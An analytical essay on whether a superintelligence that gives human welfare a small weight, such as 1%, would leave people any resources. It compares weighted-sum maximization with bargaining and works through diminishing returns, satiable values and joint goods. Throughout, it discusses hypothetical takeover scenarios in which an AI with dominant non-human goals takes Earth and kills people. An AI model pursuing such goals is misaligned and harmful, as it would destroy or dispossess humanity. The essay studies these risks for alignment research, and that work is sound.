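# Weighted-sum and bargaining models of how a superintelligence would divide resources among its values

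## The question, the argument and the terms needed to state it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Most writing on the dangers of such a system is about whether it would care about people at all. A narrower question is what people would receive if it cared about them a little but cared about other things much more. That depends on how the system settles conflicts among its values, and two standard models of this process give very different answers.

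Suppose an AI controls one unit of resources, which it can divide as finely as it likes. The unit represents everything the AI could ever use, including the Earth. The AI has two values. The human-welfare term measures how well people live and has a weight of 0.01. The dominant term combines everything else the AI values, whether one goal or many, and has a weight of 0.99. Each value increases at a constant rate with the resources it receives, so the last hundredth of the unit adds as much to a value as the first.

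If the AI multiplies each value's score by its weight, adds the results and picks the division with the highest total, the human-welfare term gets a share of 0. If the same AI, with the same weights, instead divides the unit as two bargainers would, one for each value, the human-welfare term gets 0.01. This assumes that bargaining power is proportional to weight and that neither side gets anything if they fail to agree. People depend on some of the resources in the unit and are made of some of them, so the choice of rule could determine whether humanity survives.

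### Utility, weight and share

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent (or, here, one of its values) ranks higher. In the example, each value has its own utility function. The human-welfare term equals the fraction of the unit that people get, so it is 0.3 if they get three tenths. The dominant term equals the fraction left over, which is 0.7 in that case.

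A weight of 0.01 means nothing until the scales are fixed, because utility has no natural unit. In the example, both scales run from 0 (no resources) to 1 (all of them). Rescaling the human-welfare scores to run from 0 to 100, without changing the weights, would raise the most that term can add to the weighted sum from 0.01 to 1. That is more than the other term's maximum of 0.99, so people would get everything.

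Real choices have uncertain results, and expected utility extends the idea to them: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up. A plan that gives people half the unit for certain has an expected utility of 0.5 for the human-welfare term. A gamble with a 60% chance of the whole unit and a 40% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.6, so the term favours the gamble. (Most people would find that reckless with everyone's life at stake, which is some indication of how strong the constant-rate assumption is.)

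Gambles like this one also define an agent's utilities. John von Neumann proposed to infer them from the agent's preferences between lotteries. For example, if the agent is indifferent between half the unit for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, then half the unit has a utility of 0.5. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy if it is to maximize expected utility when choosing between lotteries. One is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. The axioms constrain the preferences of the agent as a whole, but by themselves they do not determine how much each of its values should count.

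An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several values into one choice. Weighted-sum maximization and bargaining are both aggregation rules. Each value enters the rule with a weight, a number for how much it counts, and comes out with a share, the fraction of all resources that the AI spends on it. Weights and shares are easy to confuse. A reader told that a value makes up "one percent of what the AI cares about" may assume that it gets one percent of the world.

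Efficiency alone does not decide between the two answers, because both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no value can be satisfied more without another being satisfied less. A division that leaves a tenth of the unit idle is off the frontier, because the AI could use the idle tenth for either value without taking anything from the other. Every division that uses the whole unit is on it, including the one in which people get nothing and the one in which they get a hundredth.

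### Where the question arose

The hope that a small weight might be enough took its current form in 2022, in discussions of shard theory, a research programme on how training by reward forms values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and favours certain results. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) supposed that training leaves an AI with some shards that favour human values among many that do not. He expected the friendly shards to be people's "representatives on the inside" and bargain on their behalf as the AI grew more capable. They might win only a small fraction of the AI's blended utility function, but he wrote that "a small fraction of our lightcone is quite a lot". Our lightcone is the part of the universe that anything starting from here could ever reach.

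Udell's sentence moves from a weight, which is a fraction of a utility function, to a share, which is a fraction of the universe. The two can differ. In the example with constant gains, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum allocates none of the universe to human welfare, even though human welfare has a weight of 0.01.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a fuller case that December in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner 2022). He argued against trying to specify a flawless objective and then training an AI to care about nothing else. He expected AIs to learn many values by default, and thought that not all of them had to match human ones. He also pointed to gains from trade among an agent's values. Someone who wants both apples and bananas can buy them in one trip and pay for the fuel once. Similarly, if a power-seeking value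 gives up half the weight in the AI's final utility function to human-compatible values, it is still more than half satisfied. Turner called such an internal compromise a values handshake. He concluded that people survive as long as the AI "meaningfully cares about" human-compatible values. This assumes that the AI's values work together in the way he described, which he considered a separate, complicated question.

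The question came up within weeks, in an online discussion of whether dangerous AIs have to be expected utility maximizers. One participant said that an AI with several objectives would be far safer than an AI with one. A critic replied that human values might then get only a small share of the universe, and that this could itself be an existential catastrophe because the future would be worth so much less than it could have been. Turner answered that it must be easier to align part of an AI's motivations perfectly than to align all of them. He said that the more interests are represented in the bargaining, the more likely it is, other things equal, that some of them are aligned.

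The critic was apparently Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory. The critic referred to his earlier comment about the research of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and a comment by Dai fits the description. In it, Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked promising only because it was less "mature" and had been criticized less. The critic now suspected the same of shard theory and asked, among other things, how the shards resolve conflicts. Turner called his questions great points and left them open.

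Turner's remark about the table is correct but incomplete, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an AI has a single interest, with a 1% chance of being aligned, people have a 1% chance of an AI that is wholly on their side. If it instead has a hundred interests of equal weight, each with an independent 1% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned rises to about 63%, but the expected combined weight of the aligned interests is still 1%. People are then much more likely to have some weight in the AI's decisions, but that weight is likely to be small. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a small weight would get them.

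### Inside one mind

The bargain here is between the values of a single AI. The human-welfare term gets its influence from its place in the AI's own motivation, and would have that influence even if people were entirely powerless. A bargain between an AI and human beings is a different problem, and a harder one for the humans, who would need something to offer or threaten. Another participant in the same discussion objected that cooperation collapses without enforcement, and that people could enforce an agreement on a superhuman intelligence about as well as animals can enforce one on people. That objection concerns a bargain between the AI and humans, and the same participant later took much of it back.

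"Bargaining" can be shorthand for a calculation that picks the division negotiators would have reached, so a bargaining model doesn't require values to scheme or haggle, though some shard theorists do expect large shards to behave like negotiators.

### The hopeful argument, step by step

Neither Udell nor Turner set the reasoning out as a list of premises. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. The AI has a distinct human-welfare term.
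2. The term keeps some weight as the AI reflects on its values.
3. The AI combines its values by a rule that gives each a share in line with its weight.
4. So people get a real share of the resources.

Someone who denies (1) holds that none of the AI's values favors people. Training may have produced no concern for them, or a concern that matches human welfare in familiar situations but departs from it elsewhere. In the second case, the influence attributed to concern for people belongs to a different value. The critic of 2022 asked how an AI would correct a distorted version of human values that would be catastrophic if the AI pursued it directly. Partly successful training might also leave one value that is slightly wrong throughout instead of a separate, correct value of small weight, so there would be no weight of 0.01 to reason about.

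Someone who denies (2) grants that the term exists at first but expects it to disappear. A capable AI might examine its own motives, find that some of them conflict, and revise them until it no longer wants to change them. Turner recognized this danger and imagined having an aversion to spiders that is active only when he sees one. On reflection he finds the aversion silly, since spiders are interesting, and gets rid of it through exposure therapy. A weak concern for people could disappear the same way, and he thought there were thresholds of caring below which people get no value. The single number in the example is also questionable. Turner doubted that a value has one overall strength, because it may be strong in some contexts and inactive in others, and the weight that matters is the one left when reflection ends.

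The two models differ on premise (3). An AI can satisfy (1) and (2) but fail (3). Its concern for human welfare is real, correct in content and lasting, but it never allocates any resources to that concern because something it cares about more can always use them. Such an AI might still choose the kinder of two plans that were equally good by its dominant term, but these ties would be rare if gains from additional resources were constant and every atom had a use.

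The premise is stronger than the conclusion requires. People could get a real share under a rule that is not proportional, and even a weighted sum can leave them something if the constant-rate assumption fails, for example because the dominant term stops increasing after a certain amount of resources. So refuting (3) would show that a positive weight doesn't guarantee people a share, but not that they would get nothing.

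What counts as a "real share" in (4) depends partly on what one hopes for. One percent of the Milky Way's stars is at least a billion, far more than humans need to live comfortably. A share of 0.01 is therefore nearly as good as a share of 1 to someone who mainly wants people now alive and their descendants to survive, but it loses 99% of the future's value to someone who thinks twice the resources would make the future twice as good. Udell's "quite a lot" and the critic's "existential catastrophe" are both defensible descriptions of the same division, even if the two men agree on every number in it.

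## Why a weighted sum can leave a minor value with nothing

The share of 0 in the opening example follows from a few lines of algebra. Let x be the share of resources that goes to human welfare, so the dominant term gets 1 − x. Each unit of resources adds k_h to the human-welfare score if the AI spends it on people, or k_o to the dominant term's score if it doesn't. With weights w_h and w_o, a weighted-sum maximizer chooses the x that makes this total largest:

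w_h k_h x + w_o k_o (1 − x)

Collecting the parts that contain x gives:

w_o k_o + (w_h k_h − w_o k_o) x

Plotted against x, this is a straight line whose slope is the expression in brackets. The line is highest at x = 1 if it slopes up and at x = 0 if it slopes down. Either way, the optimum is a corner solution, where one value gets everything and the other gets nothing.

With weights of 0.01 and 0.99 and both k's equal to 1, the total is 0.99 − 0.98x. If people get one hundredth of the unit, the total falls from 0.99 to 0.9802. That hundredth adds 0.0001 through human welfare, but it would add 0.0099 if the AI spent it on the dominant term. Because gains are constant, the same 99-to-1 comparison applies to every hundredth, regardless of how the earlier ones were spent, so the total is highest when people get nothing.

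### The sudden switch

Suppose the AI gets better at turning resources into human welfare, so that k_h rises while k_o stays at 1.

| k_h | Total if people get nothing | Total if people get everything | Share for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | any (a tie) |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |

The AI can become 98 times as good at helping people and still give them nothing. A further gain of about 2% then gives them the whole unit. With k_h at 100, a discovery that made the dominant term's projects 2% more productive would raise the total in the second column to 1.0098, and people would go back to getting nothing.

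The switch is just as abrupt when the AI is unsure how much good its resources would do. It puts the expected values of k_h and k_o into the formula, which stays linear. If k_h has an even chance of being 0 or 300, its expected value is 150, so the AI gives everything to people despite the even chance that this does no good.

A compromise is possible only at the tie. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, work through the same case with costs to minimize instead of scores to maximize. One end of the range is best when the first weight is larger, the other end is best when the second is larger, and every point ties when the weights are equal. They also prove that ties between different trade-offs are rare in general. With two objectives, at most a countable set of weight ratios can produce such ties, whatever the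 shape of the problem, so a ratio drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of producing one. An AI whose weights did produce a tie would be indifferent between sparing people and not sparing them.

With more than two values, the AI multiplies each value's weight by its k and spends everything on the value with the highest product. This can help a minor value. Suppose human welfare has a weight of 0.02, each of 98 other values has a weight of 0.01, and all the k's are equal. Human welfare gets the entire unit, although 98% of the weight is on other things. Human welfare would get nothing if a single rival had a higher product, or if the same resources could serve several values whose products added up to more. For example, if one kind of data centre served fifty of the 98 values at full strength, their combined weight would be 0.50, and the AI would spend everything on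 those data centres.

Turner estimates that a value can give up half the final weight and stay more than half satisfied, but this estimate relies on this kind of overlap. If two values with equal k's compete for every unit, a value whose weight falls from 0.51 to 0.49 loses all its resources.

### A sloping line on a straight frontier

A graph shows the same result, with the human-welfare score on the horizontal axis and the dominant term's score on the vertical axis. With both k's equal to 1, the Pareto frontier is a straight line from (0, 1), where people get nothing, to (1, 0), where they get everything. Outcomes with equal weighted totals also lie on straight lines, and the weights set their slope. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, these lines are nearly flat, with a slope of about −0.0101. The optimum is the last point on the frontier that such a line touches as it moves upward, which is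 (0, 1).

Raising k_h to 100 stretches the frontier to the right, so that it ends at (100, 0) and falls by only 0.01 per unit. The sliding line is now very slightly steeper than the frontier, so it leaves the frontier at the other end, (100, 0). The line lies along the whole frontier only when the slopes match, which is the tie again.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) uses this picture to show how the outcome depends on the frontier's shape. If the frontier bulges toward better outcomes, the sliding line can touch it partway along, and changing the weights moves the point of contact. The frontier would sag inward if each value gained more from concentrated resources than from divided ones, and then the line could reach only the two ends, whatever the weights. The textbook warns against using a weighted sum when the shape is unknown in advance, since the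 method tends toward extreme solutions.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) reports that even on a bulging frontier, the weighted sum has its optimum at an endpoint rather than a compromise when the slope set by the weights matches no part of the curve. This is most likely when the weights are very unequal, as 0.01 and 0.99 are.

A different rule can reach the middle of a straight frontier. Klemenc and Scagliotti also consider an agent that measures how far each objective falls short of its best possible level, raises the shortfall to a power greater than 1, and minimizes the weighted sum of the results. If the power is 2 and the weights are 0.01 for human welfare and 0.99 for the other objective, their formula gives human welfare a share of exactly 0.01. Squaring makes each further loss to a value count more than the one before, much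 as diminishing returns would.

### What a weight of 1% means

So far k_h has stood for a fact about the world, how much good a unit of resources does for people, but its value also depends on the units of the score. Changing the human-welfare scale from 0 to 1 into 0 to 100 has the same effect on the choice as a real hundredfold gain in efficiency, because only the product of weight and k enters the sum.

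The statement "the AI puts a weight of 1% on human welfare" is therefore incomplete without an exchange rate between concrete things, such as how many stars the AI would divert from its other projects so that one more city of people could live well.

The same problem arises with groups of people. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a weighted sum in which each group's weight is its size, and notes two drawbacks. The sum requires direct comparisons between different groups' utilities, which are hard to justify in advance, and it favours minorities with strong opinions. In the last row of the table above, for example, a value with a weight of 0.01 wins because its scores are so large. The Nash bargaining solution avoids the first drawback because changing the units of one group's utility doesn't change the outcome it selects.

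Philosophers have looked for a principled common scale. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to add up the theories' scores for each option, weighted by how probable each theory seems. The arithmetic is the same for an AI's weighted sum, with values in place of theories and weights in place of probabilities. One method scales by range, so that the gap between the best and worst options is equal for every theory. Another equalizes the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean.

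In the opening example, where one unit is divided, normalizing by range gives the same result as normalizing by variance. The human-welfare score is x and the dominant term's score is 1 − x, so the two scores have the same range and the same variance across any set of divisions. The methods give different results when far fewer outcomes score well on one value than on the other.

Suppose the AI can choose among a million plans, or mix them in any proportion. One plan lets people live well and scores 1 for human welfare, while all the others score 0. Half the plans score 1 for the dominant term, and the rest, including the one that is good for people, score 0. The weights are still 0.01 for human welfare and 0.99 for the dominant term.

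- Scaled by range, both values run from 0 to 1. The plan that is good for people earns a total of 0.01 and the dominant term's plans earn 0.99, so the dominant term gets everything.
- To scale by variance, divide each score by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 0.001 for human welfare and 0.5 for the dominant term. A good outcome for people is now worth 1,000 and one for the dominant term is worth 2. The weighted totals are 10 and 1.98, so people get everything.

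Nothing about the world or the weights differs between the two cases.

Variance scaling can also reduce a minor value's influence. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe a case in which Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Scaling by range makes a lie as bad on the absolutist scale as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so even at 1% confidence the ban outweighs saving her family, and she must not lie. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors find this conclusion incredible. Equalizing variance instead gives the ban less influence, because the absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two widely separated groups and so has a large variance for its range.

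They prefer variance because they think equally probable theories should have equal influence. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is the standard deviation. They acknowledge that another standard way of measuring distance gives the range instead. A second argument, adapted from the study of voting power, requires that a tiny increase in confidence in any theory bring the same expected gain by that theory's own scores. Only variance scaling meets this requirement. Their conclusion in favour of variance is tentative, and a collaborator on the search was more pessimistic, writing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

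That post also points out that if any such method always ends on the Pareto frontier and doesn't let one value dictate, its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. In the example of the million plans, suppose 99% are removed, but the one that is good for people remains and the plans are still evenly split on the dominant term. The AI has lost nothing it could want, since thousands of equally good plans remain. But the standard deviation for human welfare is now about 0.01, so the plan that is good for people has a weighted total of only 1, and the dominant term gets everything again.

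Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose fixing the scale once, over all the choices an agent might ever face, and weighting each option by its probability before any evidence. This stops the scale from shifting between decisions, but it also makes people's survival depend on how the AI assigns those probabilities.

An AI that has learned several values separately has to put them on one scale to combine them, and how it does this could matter more than how strong each value was. An AI with settled preferences between human welfare and everything else doesn't have this problem, because its preferences already determine how much of one it would give up for the other.

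### Attributes that the objective omits

Writers on AI risk worried about weights of zero before anyone asked about small weights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that a system optimizing some of the variables in a problem will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of a mentioned attribute always raises the robot's score. Every attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising it uses limited resources. The robot raises its score as far as those resources allow. Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at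 its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into a mentioned attribute and raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which this becomes arbitrarily bad for the person. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must either exhaust the available resources or make things worse, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. As an example, they simulate a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It also eventually falls with every other pair of attributes in the objective.

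A referee for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, complained that its argument depended heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. It does, and the opening example makes a similar assumption, that one more atom always increases the dominant term.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to the second theorem instead. The theorem excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and it doesn't show that optimization will make things worse than they are now. In his example, a person values happiness and beauty equally, and each further unit of either takes twice the resources of the one before. The best mix the resources allow is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. A robot told to maximize happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than a world that started with 3 of each, but slightly better than one that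 started with 2 of each.

Neth's simpler condition for harm is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that any world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than today's. For most people's values, human survival easily meets that condition.

His example can also show that a small weight may have the same effect as no weight. If the robot maximizes a weighted sum of the two features and beauty has a weight of 0.1, it ends with 1 unit of beauty and about 4.17 of happiness. At a weight of 0.05 or 0.01, it ends with no beauty, even though the frontier here bulges in a way that favours compromise.

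Weights of 0.01 and 0 can lead to the same world, but the outcomes can differ when circumstances change. In the opening example, a large enough rise in k_h gives a value with a weight of 0.01 a share of 1. A value with a weight of 0 would still get nothing, because zero times any k_h is zero.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2020 model to agents that care about every attribute but trade them off wrongly. These agents can use a weighted sum or any other continuous rule that always counts more of each attribute as better. When the possible outcomes are bounded, every point on the Pareto frontier is some such agent's top choice, including points where one attribute is at its minimum. The theorem shows that these agents are possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

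One example is a restaurant run by an agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. To serve more meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. But if it gives satisfaction any positive weight, it won't reduce satisfaction unless doing so lets it serve more meals. If hot food costs no more than cold and pleases customers more, this agent serves it hot, while an agent that counts only meals has no reason to prefer either.

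## When a weighted sum still provides for a minor value

The corner solution depends on three assumptions besides the aggregation rule: an extra unit of resources always adds the same amount to a value's score, every resource suits both values equally well, and no unit can serve both at once. The examples below drop these assumptions one at a time. The AI still maximizes a weighted sum, with weights of 0.01 for human welfare and 0.99 for the dominant term unless stated otherwise.

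### Diminishing returns

A value has diminishing returns if each further unit of resources adds less to its score than the one before. Economists often use scores of the form c^(1−g)/(1−g), where c is the amount of resources a value receives and g is a positive number that sets how fast returns fall. A little more c then adds to the score in proportion to c^(−g). At g = 1, doubling what a value already has halves the worth of a little more, and at g = 2 it cuts that worth to a quarter. (The formula breaks down at exactly g = 1, where the natural logarithm of c takes its place.)

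The total is highest when the last bit of resources spent on people adds as much to it as the last bit spent on the dominant term. Otherwise the AI could gain by moving a bit across. If x is the share for people, this means:

w_h x^(−g) = w_o (1 − x)^(−g)

The ratio of the two shares is therefore:

x / (1 − x) = (w_h / w_o)^(1/g)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the AI becomes ten times as good at turning resources into human welfare.

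| g | Share for people | Share after the tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10^−20 | about 10^−11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

When returns fall very slowly, the result is close to the corner solution, and when they fall fast, people get a larger share than their weight. Shares now change smoothly as the AI's abilities change, rather than switching suddenly from nothing to everything. At g = 2 the improvement lowers people's share, since they need less to reach the same score, but they are still better off because 0.03 of the unit now does as much for them as 0.3 did before.

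At g = 1, the share equals the weight, whatever the AI's abilities. A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the weighted product that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes, so the two models agree here. Some human spending follows a similar pattern. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that people who learn that a charity does a huge amount of good per dollar very rarely give it more. They seem to give a fixed fraction of what they have, regardless of how much good each dollar does.

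In the table, both values' scores depend on resources in the same way. If only one value has diminishing returns, the division depends heavily on which one it is. For example, both scores could run from 0 to 1, with one proportional to resources and the other to their square root.

- If human welfare has the square root, people get about 0.000025 of the unit.
- If the dominant term has it, people get nothing. Even when the dominant term has the whole unit, a little more still adds to the total at a rate of 0.495, against 0.01 for human welfare.

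People are protected here because the human-welfare term is steep near zero. The square root's slope is infinite at zero, so a small enough first amount of resources adds more to the total when it goes to people than it would in any other use. Diminishing returns without that steepness may not be enough. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, both features had diminishing returns, but the first bit of beauty had only limited value, and at a weight of 0.05 the robot produced no beauty.

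A value with diminishing returns also gets a shrinking share as resources grow if a rival value has constant returns. Forethought describes a single ruler with $100 trillion. His utility rises with the square root of his spending on basics such as food and shelter, linearly with his spending on simulations of himself, and linearly but far more slowly with spending on a good that everyone values. He spends $400 on basics, nothing on the shared good and the rest on simulations. If his fortune doubled, he would still spend $400 on basics. People in an AI's care could likewise have a fixed allowance that becomes a smaller share of the AI's resources as it expands. Whether that is bad for them depends on how large the allowance is.

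Forethought expects linear preferences, which have constant returns, to matter most in the long run. Very rich people soon have nearly all they want of anything with diminishing returns, so any linear preference they have will determine most of their spending. People without linear preferences would also be less willing to trade safe resources near Earth for a larger, riskier claim further out, so they might end up controlling little. Forethought is openly unsure of these predictions, which are about people. If they also hold for AIs, the AI that ends up with most of the resources is likely to have a nearly linear dominant term.

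### Satiable values

A satiable value is one that a limited amount of resources can meet. Suppose meeting people's needs takes a fraction s of all resources. The human-welfare score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as people receive that fraction, then stays at 1 however much more they get. Until the score reaches 1, each unit of resources given to people adds w_h/s to the weighted sum, while a unit used for the dominant term adds w_o. The AI therefore meets people's needs if w_h/s is greater than w_o.

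If meeting a minor value's needs takes one billionth of all resources, a weight of one in a million is a thousand times the weight required. By meeting those needs, the AI gives up about a billionth of its total weighted sum and gains a millionth.

The outcome is still all or nothing, except that "all" now means everything people need. A weight of two billionths is enough to get it, while half a billionth gets them nothing. Extra weight above the threshold makes no difference as long as the dominant term has the greater weight, so people receive the same billionth at 0.4 as at 0.000001.

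A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave an example with whole numbers. Killing a living person costs the AI 1 point. A star adds 10 points if humans have the use of it and 1,000 if the AI does. Killing all eight billion people would then cost as much as the AI gains from eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star to use as they like, because it can always get a hundred times as much from the star itself. This AI has two kinds of concern for people, one for those now living and one for whatever they might do with more, and only the concern for the living affects what it does. (The reader put the chance of an AI with such values at about 1%, mostly from doubt that training would produce concern for the right thing.)

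Whether a small weight gets people anything depends on what the human-welfare term counts. If it counts good human lives without limit, fully satisfying it takes the whole universe. Then s is 1, the first billionth of resources brings only a billionth of full satisfaction, and the corner solution returns, so people get nothing whether the weight is one in a million or one in a hundred. At small weights, the people now alive do better under a term that values only their living well than under one that values human flourishing without limit.

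The dominant term could instead be satiable. If nine tenths of the resources satisfy it completely, the last tenth goes to people as long as their weight is positive, even if it is only one in a trillion. Some AIs may well have aims that take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, which its developers could arrange without changing the model they deploy. The same essay warns that satiation does not scale indefinitely as a safety method.

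One difficulty is that the dominant term includes everything else the AI values, so it is satiable only if every part of it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this is unlikely. In a 2024 essay on the institute's site, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he supposes that training leaves an AI with a utility function in a hundred uncontrolled pieces. He argues that at least one piece probably covers enough of the world that the AI can always do slightly better by spending a little more energy. Limiting how far a goal reaches takes extra machinery, so unlimited goals are simpler. He adds that an AI content with a "good enough" result might still build a successor that never stops, since building one would also be good enough.

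One open-ended goal is enough to make an AI want all available resources, but the resources won't necessarily go to that goal. Suppose goals that need very few resources to satisfy fully have 0.94 of the weight, one open-ended goal has 0.05, and human welfare has 0.01. If the value of both human welfare and the open-ended goal is linear in resources, nearly everything goes to the open-ended goal. If that goal's weight were 0.005 and the satiable goals had the extra 0.045, people would get nearly everything. Once an AI has met its satiable goals, human welfare has to outweigh only the goals that remain, and their weight may be far less than the 0.99 that all the other goals had together.

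### Uneven resources

Resources differ in how well they serve each value, so the AI should compare the two values separately for each resource. Suppose human welfare has a weight of 0.01 and the dominant term has a weight of 0.99. Suppose also that a unit of Earth produces 1,000 times as much human welfare as progress on the dominant term, while a unit of anything else produces equal amounts of both. On Earth, the weighted value of using a unit for people is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 0.99 for the dominant term. Elsewhere, it is 0.01 against 0.99. The AI therefore gives Earth to people and everything else to the dominant term, even though both scores are linear.

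Economists call this comparative advantage. *Framing Practicum* explains it with two orchards, Xenia and Yuma, that both grow apples and bananas. Growing one more apple means giving up more bananas in one orchard than in the other. If each orchard shifts a little toward the fruit it is relatively better at growing, together they produce half a unit more bananas and just as many apples. Turner expects an AI's values to benefit from similar specialization. For example, one sort of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for making staples.

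How much this helps people depends on both the weight and the size of the advantage. At a weight of 0.01, Earth has to be more than 99 times as good for people as for the dominant term, and at a weight of one in a million, about a million times as good.

Earth has a large advantage for people, who already live there and would need new habitats anywhere else. But it could also be unusually useful for the dominant term. An AI built on Earth would start its expansion there, and a tonne of metal used in its first factories may be worth more to it than many tonnes in another solar system a thousand years later. The 1,000 in the example could easily be 10 in the years when people's survival is at stake, and the AI would then give Earth to the dominant term as well.

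### Joint goods

So far every unit has gone to one value or the other, but some plans serve both. Suppose one plan gives the dominant term 99.5% of its maximum and human welfare a score of 0.8. Its total is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.993. Giving everything to the dominant term yields 0.99, so the AI chooses the plan that serves both. It would do so as long as the plan reduced the dominant term by less than about 0.8%. On the previous section's graph, this plan lies well outside the straight line between the two extremes, so the frontier bulges outward.

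Turner's shopping trip, in which someone buys apples and bananas together and pays for the fuel once, is a weaker case than a joint good, though it looks like one. Sharing the trip makes apples cheaper only for someone who was going to buy some anyway. Suppose the shopper has $10, a trip costs $2 in fuel, each piece of fruit costs $1, and the weights are 0.99 for bananas and 0.01 for apples. Two trips would leave $6 for fruit, and one trip leaves $8. But a weighted-sum maximizer with constant gains from each piece of fruit spends all $8 on bananas, for a total of 7.92. Replacing one banana with an apple lowers the total to 6.94.

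If the shopper wants no more than six bananas, $2 is left after paying for the fuel and the bananas. That buys two apples on the same trip, whereas a separate trip for apples would use all $2 on fuel.

Turner gives an example about timing in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 post about training an AI to make diamonds. The AI has learned to look at nearby diamonds and to acquire more diamonds. When some are close by, it goes to look at them and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 others remotely. If it acquired the remote diamonds first, it could still look at the nearby ones afterwards. Changing its policy is better by both values, and Turner expects the AI to make many such changes in the values handshake that settles its goals.

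Such a change moves the AI to the Pareto frontier but doesn't determine which point on it the AI reaches. A minor value can gain from every such change and still lose all its resources when the AI later chooses among the points on the frontier, where one value can gain only if another loses.

People who trade can withhold their help unless they get something in return, a safeguard that a weighted sum lacks. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria sends several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Both are glad of the exchange, though neither would have done the same for the other's cause alone. Victoria pays because Paul could otherwise go on eating meat. An AI that held both sets of values and maximized their weighted sum wouldn't need to persuade anyone.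 It could give up meat and also keep the money for animals, if that produced the higher total.

Goods that several values favour a little are more promising. Forethought considers a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which no one else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards. Real people would be tempted to keep their simulations while the others switched, but a single AI adding up its own values doesn't have this problem.

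For example, suppose an AI has 100 values with a weight of 0.01 each. Each value gives its own favourite project a score of 1 per unit of resources and a thriving human civilization a score of 0.02. A unit spent on a favourite project adds 0.01 to the total, while a unit spent on human civilization adds 0.02, because all 100 values count it. The AI therefore spends everything on human civilization, although each value by itself favours its own project by 50 to 1. If the score for human civilization were 0.005, it would get nothing.

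This works only if the dominant term is made up of many separate values. The ruler with $100 trillion spent nothing on the shared good because he had one private project that outweighed it, and an AI with a single overriding goal would do the same. The shared good also has to include people. The data centres in the previous section were a shared good too, but they used all the resources and left none for people.

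Forethought is less hopeful about compromises that try to be nearly ideal for several goals at once. With two linear goals, even a near-perfect compromise can only double what each party gets. A hundredfold gain would require a compromise that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, and in most cases Forethought doesn't expect one to exist.

### How cheap it would be to spare people

If the human-welfare term is satiable, whether the weighted sum provides for people depends on s, the fraction of resources needed to meet their needs. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a completely indifferent AI would not spare people just because the rest of the universe is much bigger. It could harvest the Sun and the biosphere too, and it would have a reason to get rid of a species that might build a rival superintelligence. He thought that getting an AI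 to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

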